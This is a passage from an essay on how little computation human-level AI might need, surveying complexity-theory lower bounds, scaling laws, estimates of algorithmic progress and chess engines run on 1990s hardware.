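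The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues tested how well short rules can describe a working network. They called the limit on what one generation can pass to the next a "genomic bottleneck". In their experiments, a small network represented the genome. It took short labels for two artificial neurons and produced the strength of the connection between them, so it could generate all the connections of a much larger network. The researchers compressed several standard networks by orders of magnitude this way, and the regenerated networks could perform almost as well as fully trained ones before any training of their own.

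Their method shortens the description of a network but does not reduce the computation needed to run it, because once the small network has generated all the connections, the large one performs as many operations as it would have otherwise. Short programs can also be extremely slow. A few lines of code can find the factors of a 600-digit number by trying every possible divisor, but no computer would finish in the lifetime of the universe. The genome therefore suggests that the rules for learning are short, but it does not show that they need little computation.

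The small size of the human genome doesn't show that a general intelligence needs little memory to run. A person grows a brain with 1e14 synapses from a genome of 0.8 gigabytes, then fills it with years of experience. A programmer who had the genome's rules for building a brain would still need memory to store the resulting network and everything it learned.

### Looking knowledge up instead of storing it

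In 2025 Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, proposed a "cognitive core", a model with a few billion parameters that would give up most encyclopedic knowledge to be good at thinking. It would look up facts when it needed them, much as people do in libraries. Those facts would take little storage. In 2018 Trazzi and Yampolskiy put the compressed text of English Wikipedia at about 12 gigabytes, and they recommended giving an AI no more than 10 gigabytes because they worried about such easy access to knowledge.

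The best evidence that knowledge and reasoning can be separated comes from a test of factual recall. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) used 1,400 questions whose answers a model couldn't work out by reasoning. They covered seven levels of obscurity and asked for facts such as the founding year of a little-known institution or the research field of a rarely cited computer scientist. Across 93 models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the number in use at one time.

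Li then compared older and newer models of the same size. Other researchers had found that capability per parameter doubled about every 3.5 months on standard benchmarks. If factual recall had improved at the same rate, scores for a given size should have risen by about 1.3 percentage points a month. Across 100 models with known release dates, the rise was a tenth of that and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Li concludes that better methods can fit reasoning into fewer parameters, but not arbitrary facts.

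Karpathy's proposal would need this, although Li didn't build a small core or test how well one reasons with a reference library. Li also removed questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which may have made the link with size look more consistent than it is.

It is also unclear how much knowledge a core could do without. Someone with no medical training could take a complete medical library to a patient's bedside and still not know which book to open. Similarly, in Byrnes's story about Alice and Bob, Bob had the memory all along but didn't know to look for it. A mind needs a good stock of immediately usable concepts to recognize that a fact is missing and to understand it once found, and nobody knows how small that stock can be.

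A cognitive core would still be far too large for the computers in Yudkowsky's claims. With 3 billion parameters at one byte each, it would take up 3 gigabytes, nearly 200 times what a 286 could address. A Pentium could address 4 gigabytes, but home computers in 1995 usually had only 8 or 16 megabytes of memory. Running the core at three fragments of text per second, with two operations per parameter for each fragment, would take 1.8e10 FLOP/s, about 1,200 times what Intel measured for the 66-megahertz Pentium. A program for a 1995 home computer would have to fit its reasoning and its most-used concepts into a few megabytes and keep everything else on disk.

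## What mathematics can and cannot prove about the least computation

Counting the bits that a mind must read and store doesn't tell us the minimum computation it must do with them. Proving a minimum would require an exact definition of general intelligence, and researchers haven't agreed on one. The best-known attempt is the "universal intelligence" that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. It scores an agent by the reward it would earn in every environment a computer could simulate, with simpler environments counting for more. Nobody can compute this score exactly, and the definition doesn't specify what score counts as human-level.

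Complexity theorists study how much computation problems need. For decades they have tried to prove lower bounds for functions that they can define exactly, which is easier than proving one for general intelligence.

### Counting gates

One measure of computation is the size of a Boolean circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and output one. Any program that runs for a limited number of steps has an equivalent circuit that does little more work, so a task that needs a huge circuit also needs a lot of computation.

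Most functions need enormous circuits. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that most functions of n bits take about 2^n/n gates, as *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (2026) recounts. His method was simply to count. For example, there are 2^1024 ways to assign a yes or a no to every possible input of ten bits. In a circuit of 50 gates, each gate is one of 16 kinds and takes each of its two inputs from at most 60 places (the ten input bits and the 50 gates). The number of such circuits is therefore at most

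(16 × 60 × 60)^50 ≈ 2^791

At most one function in 2^233 has a circuit that small. But the count doesn't identify a single function that needs a larger one.

Finding one is extremely hard. Li and Yang (2021), in *3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions*, remarked that nobody knew of an explicit function that needs more than 10n gates, even in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) repeats the remark.

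The best method fixes the inputs one at a time and counts the gates this removes. If an input bit is set to 0, an AND gate that reads it must output 0, so that gate is no longer needed and the gates that read its output can be simplified. If a theorist can show that fixing a well-chosen input always removes at least three gates, and can repeat this for nearly all n inputs, the circuit must have started with at least about 3n gates.

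Norbert Blum proved a lower bound of 3n in 1984, a record that stood for more than 30 years. Li and Yang later raised it to about 3.1n. Yianni and Allahyar (2026) report in *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* that Mishra and Santhanam have since reached about 4n for a function that computers can calculate quickly. Other papers from late 2026, including *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* by Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues (2026), credit the same pair with 3.5n, perhaps because they cite an earlier version. The multiple also depends on which gates the theorist allows.

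A bound of 4n gates would be of little use even if somebody proved it for intelligence itself. About a million bits leave the eye each second, so the bound would be 4 million gate operations per second. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes about 160 gates, so that is about 25,000 additions per second. An Intel 286 could do that many easily.

Much stronger bounds exist for circuits with a fixed number of layers. Suppose such a circuit is built from AND and OR gates that can each read any number of inputs. Johan Håstad proved in 1989 that it must be extremely large to tell whether a long string contains an odd number of 1s, as Li and Zhong (2026) describe in *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness*. For 30 bits and two layers, it needs more than 500 million gates. With no limit on layers, 29 gates are enough if each gate has two inputs and outputs 1 only when they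 differ.

Here too, limiting the number of successive steps greatly increases the work, but the increase also depends on the kind of gate. An idealized neuron adds up its inputs and fires if the total is high enough, and 31 such neurons in two layers can do the same job. Håstad's bound therefore doesn't apply to brains or neural networks.

### When an assumption fails

When theorists can't prove that a problem is hard, they often assume it is and work out what follows. They often make this assumption about 3-SAT. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) describes 3-SAT using n on/off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names up to three switches and a position for each, and a setting of the switches obeys the rule if at least one of them is in its named position. The problem is to decide whether any setting obeys every rule. Trying every setting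 of 100 switches would take about 10^30 attempts.

The Exponential Time Hypothesis of 1999 holds that, whatever the method, the required time must grow like 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above zero, as if every setting of a fixed fraction of the switches always had to be tried. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, estimate that hundreds if not thousands of published lower bounds depend on this assumption.

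In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published an algorithm whose running time grows more slowly than the hypothesis allows. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI had checked its proof with Lean, a language for verifying proofs by computer. Outside experts, including two of the researchers behind the hypothesis, had not yet finished their review. Brunner and colleagues treat the hypothesis as false and show that many of the lower bounds remain almost as strong under an older, weaker assumption, which is also unproven.

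No one has shown that the new algorithms make any real 3-SAT problem easier. Dias and Lima worked out the constants in OpenAI's proof, assuming it is correct. For puzzles with at most a few rules per switch, OpenAI's algorithm is guaranteed to beat trying every setting only when the total number of switches and rules has more than a billion binary digits. No computer could store such a puzzle. Anthropic's guarantee applies to smaller puzzles, but *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) reports that the number of rules must still be thousands of digits long.

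Most results in complexity theory describe how the computation a problem needs grows with the problem's size, whereas the least computation needed for human-level intelligence is a single amount. Even a proof that some mental task gets exponentially harder as it gets larger would not establish how hard the task is at the size people can handle.

### Searching through every program

In 1973 Leonid Levin described a search that will find a fast program for any problem whose answers are easy to check. It runs all possible programs at once and halves a program's share of the time for each extra bit of length. If a program of L bits would find the answer by itself in t steps, the search needs at most about

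t × 2^(L+1) steps

For any given problem, 2^(L+1) is a fixed number, so in theory Levin's search is as good as the best program up to a constant factor. In practice, that factor makes the search far too slow. If the best program is 20 bits long, the search takes about two million times as long as the program itself, and if it is 100 bits long, the search takes about 2.5e30 times as long.

Özkural (2015), in *Ultimate Intelligence Part II*, applies the same reasoning to learning. He starts from the physicist Seth Lloyd's estimate that the universe may have performed no more than 1e120 operations. With no prior knowledge, a search of that size would be guaranteed to find a pattern only if it could be described in about 400 bits or fewer, the equivalent of 50 characters of plain text. If the rules for growing a brain that can learn took up even a thousandth of the human genome, they would come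 to about 6 million bits.

Levin's search could therefore never find a mind from scratch, even if one exists that needs very little computation. It would also need a quick test for general intelligence, and none exists. Özkural proposes solving the first problem by learning in stages, because what a system already knows can make the next discovery much shorter to describe.

*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) removed the huge multiplier. Its algorithm starts with any program that defines the problem correctly, however slow. One part searches all possible proofs for one showing that some other program always gives the same answers within a certain time. Another part compares these time guarantees for the given input, and a third runs the program with the best guarantee. The total time is at most five times that of the fastest program with such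 a proof, plus some smaller terms and a constant.

The constant doesn't depend on the input, but it grows exponentially with the length of the proof. If the shortest suitable proof takes 1,000 bits to write down, the constant is at least about 1e301 steps. It includes all the work of finding a good design. Hutter's algorithm gets close to the least computation needed to run a design, but uses an absurd amount to discover it.

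It would also need a correct program to begin with. A complete simulation of a person's brain might work, but then the algorithm would accept only programs that behave exactly as that brain does. Emulating a brain exactly can take far more computation than playing the games, so the fastest exact copy of a person could still be much slower than the fastest general intelligence.

Neither Levin nor Hutter gives a figure for how fast the best program is. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that certain artificial problems have no fastest program. Given any program for such a problem, another takes only about the logarithm of the first program's time on all but a finite number of inputs. Where the first program takes 2^100 steps, the second takes about 100, and a third might take seven. Hutter avoids this difficulty by considering only programs that come with proofs.

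Blum's theorem doesn't rule out a minimum amount of computation for general intelligence. Each faster program may fail to be faster on a finite set of inputs, and this set can grow with every improvement. A person meets only a finite number of situations in a lifetime. Among the programs that could handle all of them, at least one must have the lowest peak number of operations per second, because a set of whole numbers always has a smallest member. We can therefore know that a minimum exists without knowing what it is. In 1971 Blum showed that no general procedure can turn a program into one that is much faster on nearly all inputs.

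### Predictors that must be long

In *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, Legg (2006) proved a lower bound on the complexity of any program that can learn to predict a broad range of sequences. The program reads a sequence of bits and guesses the next one, and it learns the sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must itself have a complexity of about n or more.

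The proof builds a sequence that defeats the predictor. Ask the predictor for its first guess and write down the opposite. Show it that bit, ask for its second guess, and write down the opposite again. The predictor is wrong every time, so it never learns this sequence. Yet a program can generate the sequence using a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions:

complexity of the sequence ≤ complexity of the predictor + a small constant

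Since the predictor can learn every sequence of complexity up to n, the sequence it can't learn must have complexity above n. The predictor's own complexity must then be at least n minus the constant.

So no short program can learn to predict everything. Legg's theorem is about predictors that can learn every pattern up to some complexity n, and whether it matters for human-level intelligence depends on how large n has to be. For people n seems to be small, since a random-number generator a few hundred bits long can produce a sequence that nobody could learn to predict by looking at it. People still do well because most of the patterns they meet are of kinds they can handle.

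His bound also applies to a program's length, not its speed. A long program can run quickly if it uses only a small part of its code at a time. Legg also proved a limit related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. In any fixed system of mathematics, nobody can prove that a predictor's power exceeds a certain level, even if it does.

### Is learning to behave like a person intractable?

In 2024, Iris van Rooij and colleagues claimed a much more direct result in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They argued that creating human-like or human-level intelligence by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the computation required grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size. Their claim is about training and discovery, so it would not rule out a program that needs little computation to run.

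One proof concerns an engineer working under ideal conditions, who can draw as many examples of situations paired with human behaviour as she can use. She has to find a program of limited length that behaves appropriately noticeably more often than chance. The proof shows that a fast method for doing this would also solve a problem known to be hard. In that problem, either some short program predicts the examples perfectly or no short program does better than chance, and the task is to tell which. A fast solution would give fast randomized algorithms for every problem in NP, which most theorists think impossible.

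Michael Guerzhoy replied later that year in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*. He objected that the proof makes an unjustified assumption about where the examples come from. The proof allows any distribution of situations and behaviour, including ones constructed to be hard. The contradiction arises because a method that is fast on every distribution must also be fast on the hard ones. But an engineer only needs a method that works on the examples people actually produce, which might be among the easy cases.

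Guerzhoy's objection defeats the proof as it stands. The proof uses no fact about people, so the same reasoning would suggest that a computer can't feasibly learn to tell cats from dogs in photographs. Guerzhoy sees two obstacles to repairing it. "Human-like" would need a precise definition, and the analysis would have to account for each learning system's tendencies, which make some patterns much easier for it to learn than others. None of this shows that learning to behave like a person takes little computation.

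### Hard problems and ordinary ones

Gwern Branwen makes a broader version of the same point in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Ramez Naam, a writer and technologist, had argued that AI would improve slowly because most interesting problems become much harder as they grow. Gwern replied that theorems about hardness usually concern exact answers to the worst possible cases, and that practical problems rarely require exact answers or involve the worst cases.

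His examples include the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. In the worst case, every known exact method takes impractically long when there are many cities. Yet researchers have found the shortest route through 85,900 cities, and by 2007 they had a world tour of 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474 percent longer than the shortest possible.

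3-SAT and its relatives have a similar record. One planning program that Gwern cites converted a satellite-planning task from a standard competition benchmark set into a problem with about 20 million variables and 70 million rules, and found a solution in 14.5 seconds. The number of possible settings of the variables has about six million digits, but the search never had to undo a choice.

A proven lower bound may not apply to the task at hand. Sorting a million items by comparing them two at a time takes at least about 18 million comparisons in the worst case. But if the items are exam marks from 0 to 100, a program can sort them without comparing them with each other, by going through the list once to count how many times each mark appears and then writing out the marks in order.

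Some problems do seem hard in nearly every case, such as breaking a modern cipher without the key. People can't solve these problems either, so a machine could match human intelligence without solving them. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that, to defeat humanity, robots would only need "imperfect heuristics better than the imperfect heuristics" that evolution gave people. This removes an argument that general intelligence must take a lot of computation, but it doesn't establish how much computation good heuristics take.

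### How much data an unknown function takes

The amount of structure in the world also determines how many examples a learner needs. Suppose each example consists of a point with d coordinates and a slightly noisy measurement of some unknown function at that point. The learner knows only that the function is smooth, so its value and slope change gradually. In 1982 the statistician Charles Stone proved that, in the worst case, no method can make the typical error shrink faster than in proportion to

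n^(−s/(2s+d))

Here n is the number of examples, and s measures how smooth the function is. With s = 2, the error falls as n^(−0.4) in one dimension but only as n^(−0.019) in 100 dimensions. Halving the error in d dimensions then takes 2^((4+d)/2) times as many examples.

| Dimensions | Power of n by which error falls | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 5.7 times |
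| 10 | 0.14 | 128 times |
| 100 | 0.019 | 4.5e15 times |

Smooth functions are hard to learn in many dimensions because there are so many places to look. Dividing each axis into five equal parts gives five cells in one dimension, about 10 million in ten dimensions, and about 8e69 in 100. A smooth function can have a small bump in any cell and be flat everywhere else, and a learner with no example from that cell can't determine whether the bump is there.

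A learner with a million examples of an arbitrary smooth function in 100 dimensions would need 4.5e21 examples to halve its error. Just reading the 100 coordinates of every example once would take 4.5e23 operations, more than it took to train GPT-3. A small photograph has thousands of dimensions, and a person who looked at ten images a second through every waking hour would see only about 4 billion by the age of 20. If recognizing objects were as hard as learning an arbitrary smooth function, nobody could see enough examples to learn it.

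The bound becomes much weaker if the learner can assume more than smoothness. If the function is a sum of 100 functions, each of one coordinate, estimating it is almost like solving 100 one-dimensional problems. Halving the error then takes 5.7 times as much data instead of 4.5e15 times. If each function is a straight line, it takes only four times as much.

Less drastic assumptions can also help. Photographs of one face contain thousands of pixels but differ mainly in a few ways, such as head angle and lighting direction. A learner that can exploit this faces a problem with only a few dimensions. Many functions can also be built in stages that each combine only a few inputs, such as edges into shapes and then shapes into objects. In 2020 Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved that suitably designed deep networks can learn such functions at a rate that depends on the number of inputs to each stage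 rather than the total. His theorem covers how many examples the networks need, but not how much computation training takes.

But the assumptions have to be true. A learner built to add up the separate effects of its inputs will never learn that a lamp lights only when exactly one of two switches is on, however many examples it sees. Mathematicians can work out the fastest rate at which error can fall under each assumption, but they can't prove which assumptions fit language, pictures or science. Researchers have to measure how quickly error falls on those, as they do when they fit scaling laws.

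## Scaling laws and measured gains in algorithmic efficiency

For language, the best-known measurement comes from DeepMind. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 Transformers, the kind of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next fragment of text. The networks had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters and read between 5 billion and 500 billion fragments. The researchers fitted a formula to the results, often called the Chinchilla scaling law after a model they then trained:

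L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of error that falls as the model gives more probability to the fragment that comes next. N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of fragments in the training text. E is the lowest loss possible for any model of this kind, since text is never completely predictable. The second term is the extra error from too small a model, and the third is the extra error from too little text. Their sum is the reducible error.

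Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found a mistake in the fit. They recovered the data by reading the position and colour of each point in a published chart, then fitted the formula again to 240 training runs:

Original: L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.339 + 411/D^0.285

Corrected: L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

The program DeepMind used to fit its Chinchilla scaling law stopped too early, as the original researchers later confirmed. It also gave error margins so narrow that they would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original formula recommends about 70 tokens of training text per parameter, while the corrected one recommends about 20, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla itself.

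The computation used in training is proportional to N × D. Under the corrected formula, halving the second term takes 7.3 times as many parameters, and halving the third takes 6.7 times as much text. Halving the reducible error therefore takes

7.3 × 6.7 ≈ 49 times the computation

With the original constants, the answer is 7.7 × 11.4, or about 88 times.

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on about 1.4 trillion fragments of text. The corrected formula gives it a loss of 1.97, of which only 0.16 is reducible. At that loss, the model typically gives the right fragment a probability of 13.9 percent. Raising its training computation from 6e23 to 3e25 FLOP would halve the reducible loss and raise that probability to 15.0 percent. No amount of computation would raise it above 16.2 percent. But loss measures ability only indirectly, and nobody knows what loss would correspond to general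 intelligence.

Even so, language is far easier to learn than it might have been. Halving the error takes 6.7 times as much data for language, but can take 4.5e15 times as much for an arbitrary smooth function of 100 variables. The two kinds of error are measured differently, but the gap is so large that language must have a great deal of structure that Transformers can exploit.

*(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that different choices about training, testing and curve fitting can lead to quite different conclusions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) nevertheless confirmed DeepMind's advice on how to balance model size against data.

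### Better multipliers and better exponents

The Chinchilla formula describes one family of methods, Transformers trained in a particular way on a particular kind of text, so it doesn't show how much computation other methods would need. Even if it implied that a Transformer needed an enormous amount of computation to become generally intelligent, another method might need very little.

A new method can improve on an old one by reducing the computation needed to reach any given level of error by the same factor, which improves the multiplier. It can also make error fall faster as computation grows, which improves the exponent.

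Suppose there are three methods. The first follows the corrected Chinchilla formula, so it needs 49 times the computation to halve its reducible error. The second always reaches the same error as the first with a tenth of the computation. The third starts with the same error as the first for the same computation, but its exponent is twice as large, so it needs only 7 times the computation to halve its reducible error.

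| Reduction in error | Old method | Better multiplier | Better exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To a half | 49 | 4.9 | 7 |
| To a quarter | 2,400 | 240 | 49 |
| To an eighth | 120,000 | 12,000 | 340 |

The figures are multiples of the old method's starting computation. The method with the better multiplier needs less computation at first, but by the last row the method with the better exponent needs about 34 times less. A researcher with only enough computation for the experiments in the first row would choose the wrong method.

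### Estimates of algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress is the fall over time in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, with hardware held constant. If developers need a third as much computation this year as last year, a given amount of computation now achieves what three times as much did then. Researchers therefore multiply the computation used by the gain from better algorithms since some reference date, and call the result effective compute.

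The 44-fold gain that Ngo mentioned to Yudkowsky comes from Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). They measured how much computation developers later needed to match the accuracy that AlexNet, an image-recognition network, reached in 2012. By 2019 that amount had fallen by a factor of 44, or a factor of about 1.7 each year.

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI made a similar estimate for language. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the required computation fell about threefold a year, or about 22,000-fold over the whole period.

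More recent progress is harder to measure because new models soon get nearly full marks on standard tests, or benchmarks, which then can't show which models are better. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 38 benchmarks and 179 models on one scale. Each model has a number for ability and each benchmark has one for difficulty, and a model scores about 50 percent when the two are equal. Because many models have taken several of the same benchmarks, the scale can be used to compare an old model with a new one even if those two share none. GPT-4's ability is 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5's is 2.65.

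The main estimate was that the required training computation fell about sixfold a year, with a range of twofold to 50-fold across different families of models. Two other analyses of the data gave yearly reductions of tenfold and 20-fold.

The highest figures come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each level of ability, Scher found the least training computation any model had used to reach it, and measured how fast that minimum fell between 2023 and 2025. The rate varied widely between levels, from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year. The median was 16-fold, and an average weighted toward the levels with better data was about 60-fold. Overall, Scher expected a 20-fold fall over the following year.

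| Estimate | What it measured | Yearly fall in training computation |
|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, 2012–2023 | 3 times (1.5 to 64) |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Ability across 38 benchmarks | 6 times (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times (overall expectation 20, range 2 to 200) |

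### Why the estimates disagree

MIRI measures how quickly developers can repeat what others have already done. Catching up can be much faster than advancing the frontier, because later developers know that the goal is possible and may know how others reached it. They can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, called the teacher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's ability but used only 3 percent of the computation used to train the teacher. That 3 percent doesn't include the teacher's own training, which had to be done first.

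The estimates also differ in which improvements they count and how they measure ability. The threefold figure covers only the main stage of training, while the later estimates include some gains from the further training that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant. Developers sometimes tune models to particular benchmarks, which makes progress look faster than it is. Many recent models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they may have reached a score with less training only because they do more computation each time someone uses them.

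There are also few models to compare, because leading companies often don't publish how much computation they used. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and about a fifth of the training computation. A trend fitted to only those two models would imply that efficiency improves by a factor of 5^12, or 244 million, per year.

Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the sixfold estimate, argued that such extreme results showed that MIRI's method was unreliable. He suspected that the high figures came from models such as Grok 3, whose developers had made up for inefficient methods by using a lot of computation. When Scher removed Grok 3 and another suspect model, the average fell only from 57 to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew that part of the criticism but still thought the true rate was lower. Even so, he forecast a 13-fold fall in the following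 year for one level of ability.

The older estimates also have problems. The 2024 study treated all developers as equally skilled at any given time. The economist Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could distort the result, perhaps enough that the true rate is nine times lower than estimated. In the Epoch newsletter, one of the study's researchers calls the objection potentially devastating. His or her best guess is now that the required computation falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range of 2-fold to 50-fold.

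Some estimates of algorithmic progress may count the same gain twice. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes suspects that this figure includes some double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips but can't keep them all busy until its engineers rewrite the software. The company has increased its computation, but someone could count the rewriting as algorithmic progress and also count the extra chips at full value. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more about it.

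He also offers a worked example. In 2019 OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2. Seven years later, Karpathy's nanochat program could match it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that this could break down roughly as follows:

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better learning methods) × 2.5 (better use of chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

He didn't check these factors in detail. If they are about right, software and data together account for a factor of 100 in seven years, or a little less than a doubling each year. A threefold gain each year would have given a factor of about 2,200.

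### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They removed modern improvements from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more computation it then needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network, to Transformers, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so the effects of the improvements partly overlapped.

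The researchers then added other people's estimates for three changes they hadn't tested. They allowed a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts models, 3 for better data, and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into fragments:

7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6 ≈ 76

This left a factor of about 290 unexplained. To explain it, they trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. An LSTM reads text in order and carries forward a running summary, whereas a Transformer can refer directly to any earlier part of the text. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one, so the switch to Transformers had improved the scaling exponent. They found no such improvement between early and modern Transformers.

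If the same trend continued up to 1.3e22 FLOP, which the researchers take as the usual training budget of notable models in 2023, the Transformer would improve efficiency by a factor of 352. DeepMind's Chinchilla result, which corrected an earlier scaling law that recommended too little training text, would contribute another factor of 3.7. The other improvements would bring the total gain to a factor of about 3,360, within a factor of seven of the 2024 estimate.

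If so, much of the measured progress came from using a few good ideas on ever larger computers. If developers had found nothing new after the Transformer and only bought more chips, their algorithms would still appear to improve every year when compared with an LSTM, but not when compared with the first Transformer.

The rapid gains in algorithmic efficiency at large scale can't simply be extended down to a home computer. If the gain were threefold every year at every scale, the 5e26 FLOP that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4 would shrink to 1e16 in about 22 years, and methods in the 2040s could train such a model on a 1995 Pentium in two decades. But Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 1e16 FLOP, algorithms may have improved only about 20-fold over a decade or so, less than the 32-fold improvement typical of computer hardware over ten years.

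*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version of this limit, in which better algorithms increase ability only until they make full use of the available computation. After that point, further improvements to the algorithm would not help without a bigger computer. The evidence doesn't establish a limit this strict, since even the smallest models in the experiments became several times more efficient.

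The experiments have serious limits. The largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, and the researchers extrapolated the LSTM results across about five orders of magnitude. They also note that the field has spent years learning how to scale up Transformers and hardly any time on LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might narrow the gap. Slow progress at small scale also doesn't mean that small programs are near their limit, because companies with data centres have little reason to look for the best way to use 1e16 FLOP.

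Byrnes estimates in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that, apart from the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, better learning methods have improved training efficiency by less than a factor of ten since 2018. He takes this as weak evidence that researchers soon get close to the best result a given approach allows. If he is right, reaching general intelligence with many orders of magnitude less computation would probably require a new approach, as he also expects.

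### Chess on old computers

Chess has a longer record of progress than language models do, and its Elo rating system makes players from different decades easier to compare. Chess also allows a direct test of what a 1990s home computer could have done with better software.

*Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) tested Stockfish 8, one of the strongest conventional chess programs, in 10,000 simulated games. The test limited the program to the number of positions an older processor would have had time to examine. Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level, about 2,850 Elo, at 68 million instructions per second. A 100-megahertz Intel 486 from 1994 could execute about 70 million.

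Deep Blue had 30 processors and 480 specialized chess chips when it beat Kasparov in 1997. On this evidence, a desktop computer sold in 1994 could have matched him if anyone had known how to write Stockfish. The computers of the time were a hardware overhang, meaning existing machines that could run a more efficient program as soon as someone found it. The estimated gap is about ten years of hardware progress, or two to three orders of magnitude.

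So for chess, something like Yudkowsky's claim about the 1995 home computer is true. But the test was a simulation in which the program had a modern amount of memory, so a real 486 might have done somewhat worse.

The result also shows how far off Moravec's chess comparison could be. If 7e7 instructions per second are enough to match a thirtieth of Kasparov's brain, a whole brain is equivalent to about 2e9 instructions per second, tens of thousands of times less than Moravec's estimate of 1e14.

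The gains from better software show signs of a limit, though. Modern software had a smaller advantage on simulated machines from the era of the 386 chip. The author suspects that no program can do much on a machine that slow, and guesses that the total gain will stay below three orders of magnitude. Leela Chess Zero, a neural-network program, needed about twice as much computation as Stockfish to reach 3,000 Elo on a 1990s Pentium.

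Cannell has argued that programmers soon learned to exploit old hardware fully. The chess result contradicts this for the mid-1990s, when the best programs still wasted at least 99 percent of what the machines could do, but it is more consistent with his claim for the slowest computers. Another possible objection is that modern programs are good partly because programmers designed them for fast machines. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* proposed testing this by comparing Fritz, the 1995 computer chess champion, with a recent version of Stockfish, each on the hardware of its own time, and then running a modern program on the old hardware. If the modern program gained little there, much of the apparent progress would be adaptation to faster computers.

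Other fields show similar gains from algorithms. In 2013 Katja Grace compared these gains with those from hardware in chess, Go, physics simulations and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving. The gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100 percent as large. Grace warned that the figures were probably optimistic, because people tend to notice and measure problems on which progress is fast.

It is harder to say what chess implies for general intelligence. Christiano observes that superhuman chess takes less computation than an insect's brain, which suggests that the game is unusually suited to computers. Chess also has exact rules and a clear winner, so programmers can test a small change to a program by playing thousands of games overnight. They have no equally quick way to test whether a change makes a program think more like a scientist.

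### From the data centre to one graphics card

The price of running language models has also fallen quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of this came from cheaper hardware and competition between companies. Excluding those, the paper estimates that efficiency improved about threefold a year. Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of this improvement, because small models improve whenever there is a better large model for them to learn from.

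Using models released up to August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single RTX 5090, a gaming card then costing less than $2,500, could run models that matched the best in the world from 6 to 12 months earlier. A year after the June 2023 version of GPT-4 was released, Google's Gemma 2 slightly outscored it with 27 billion parameters. Epoch lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion, about 67 times as many.

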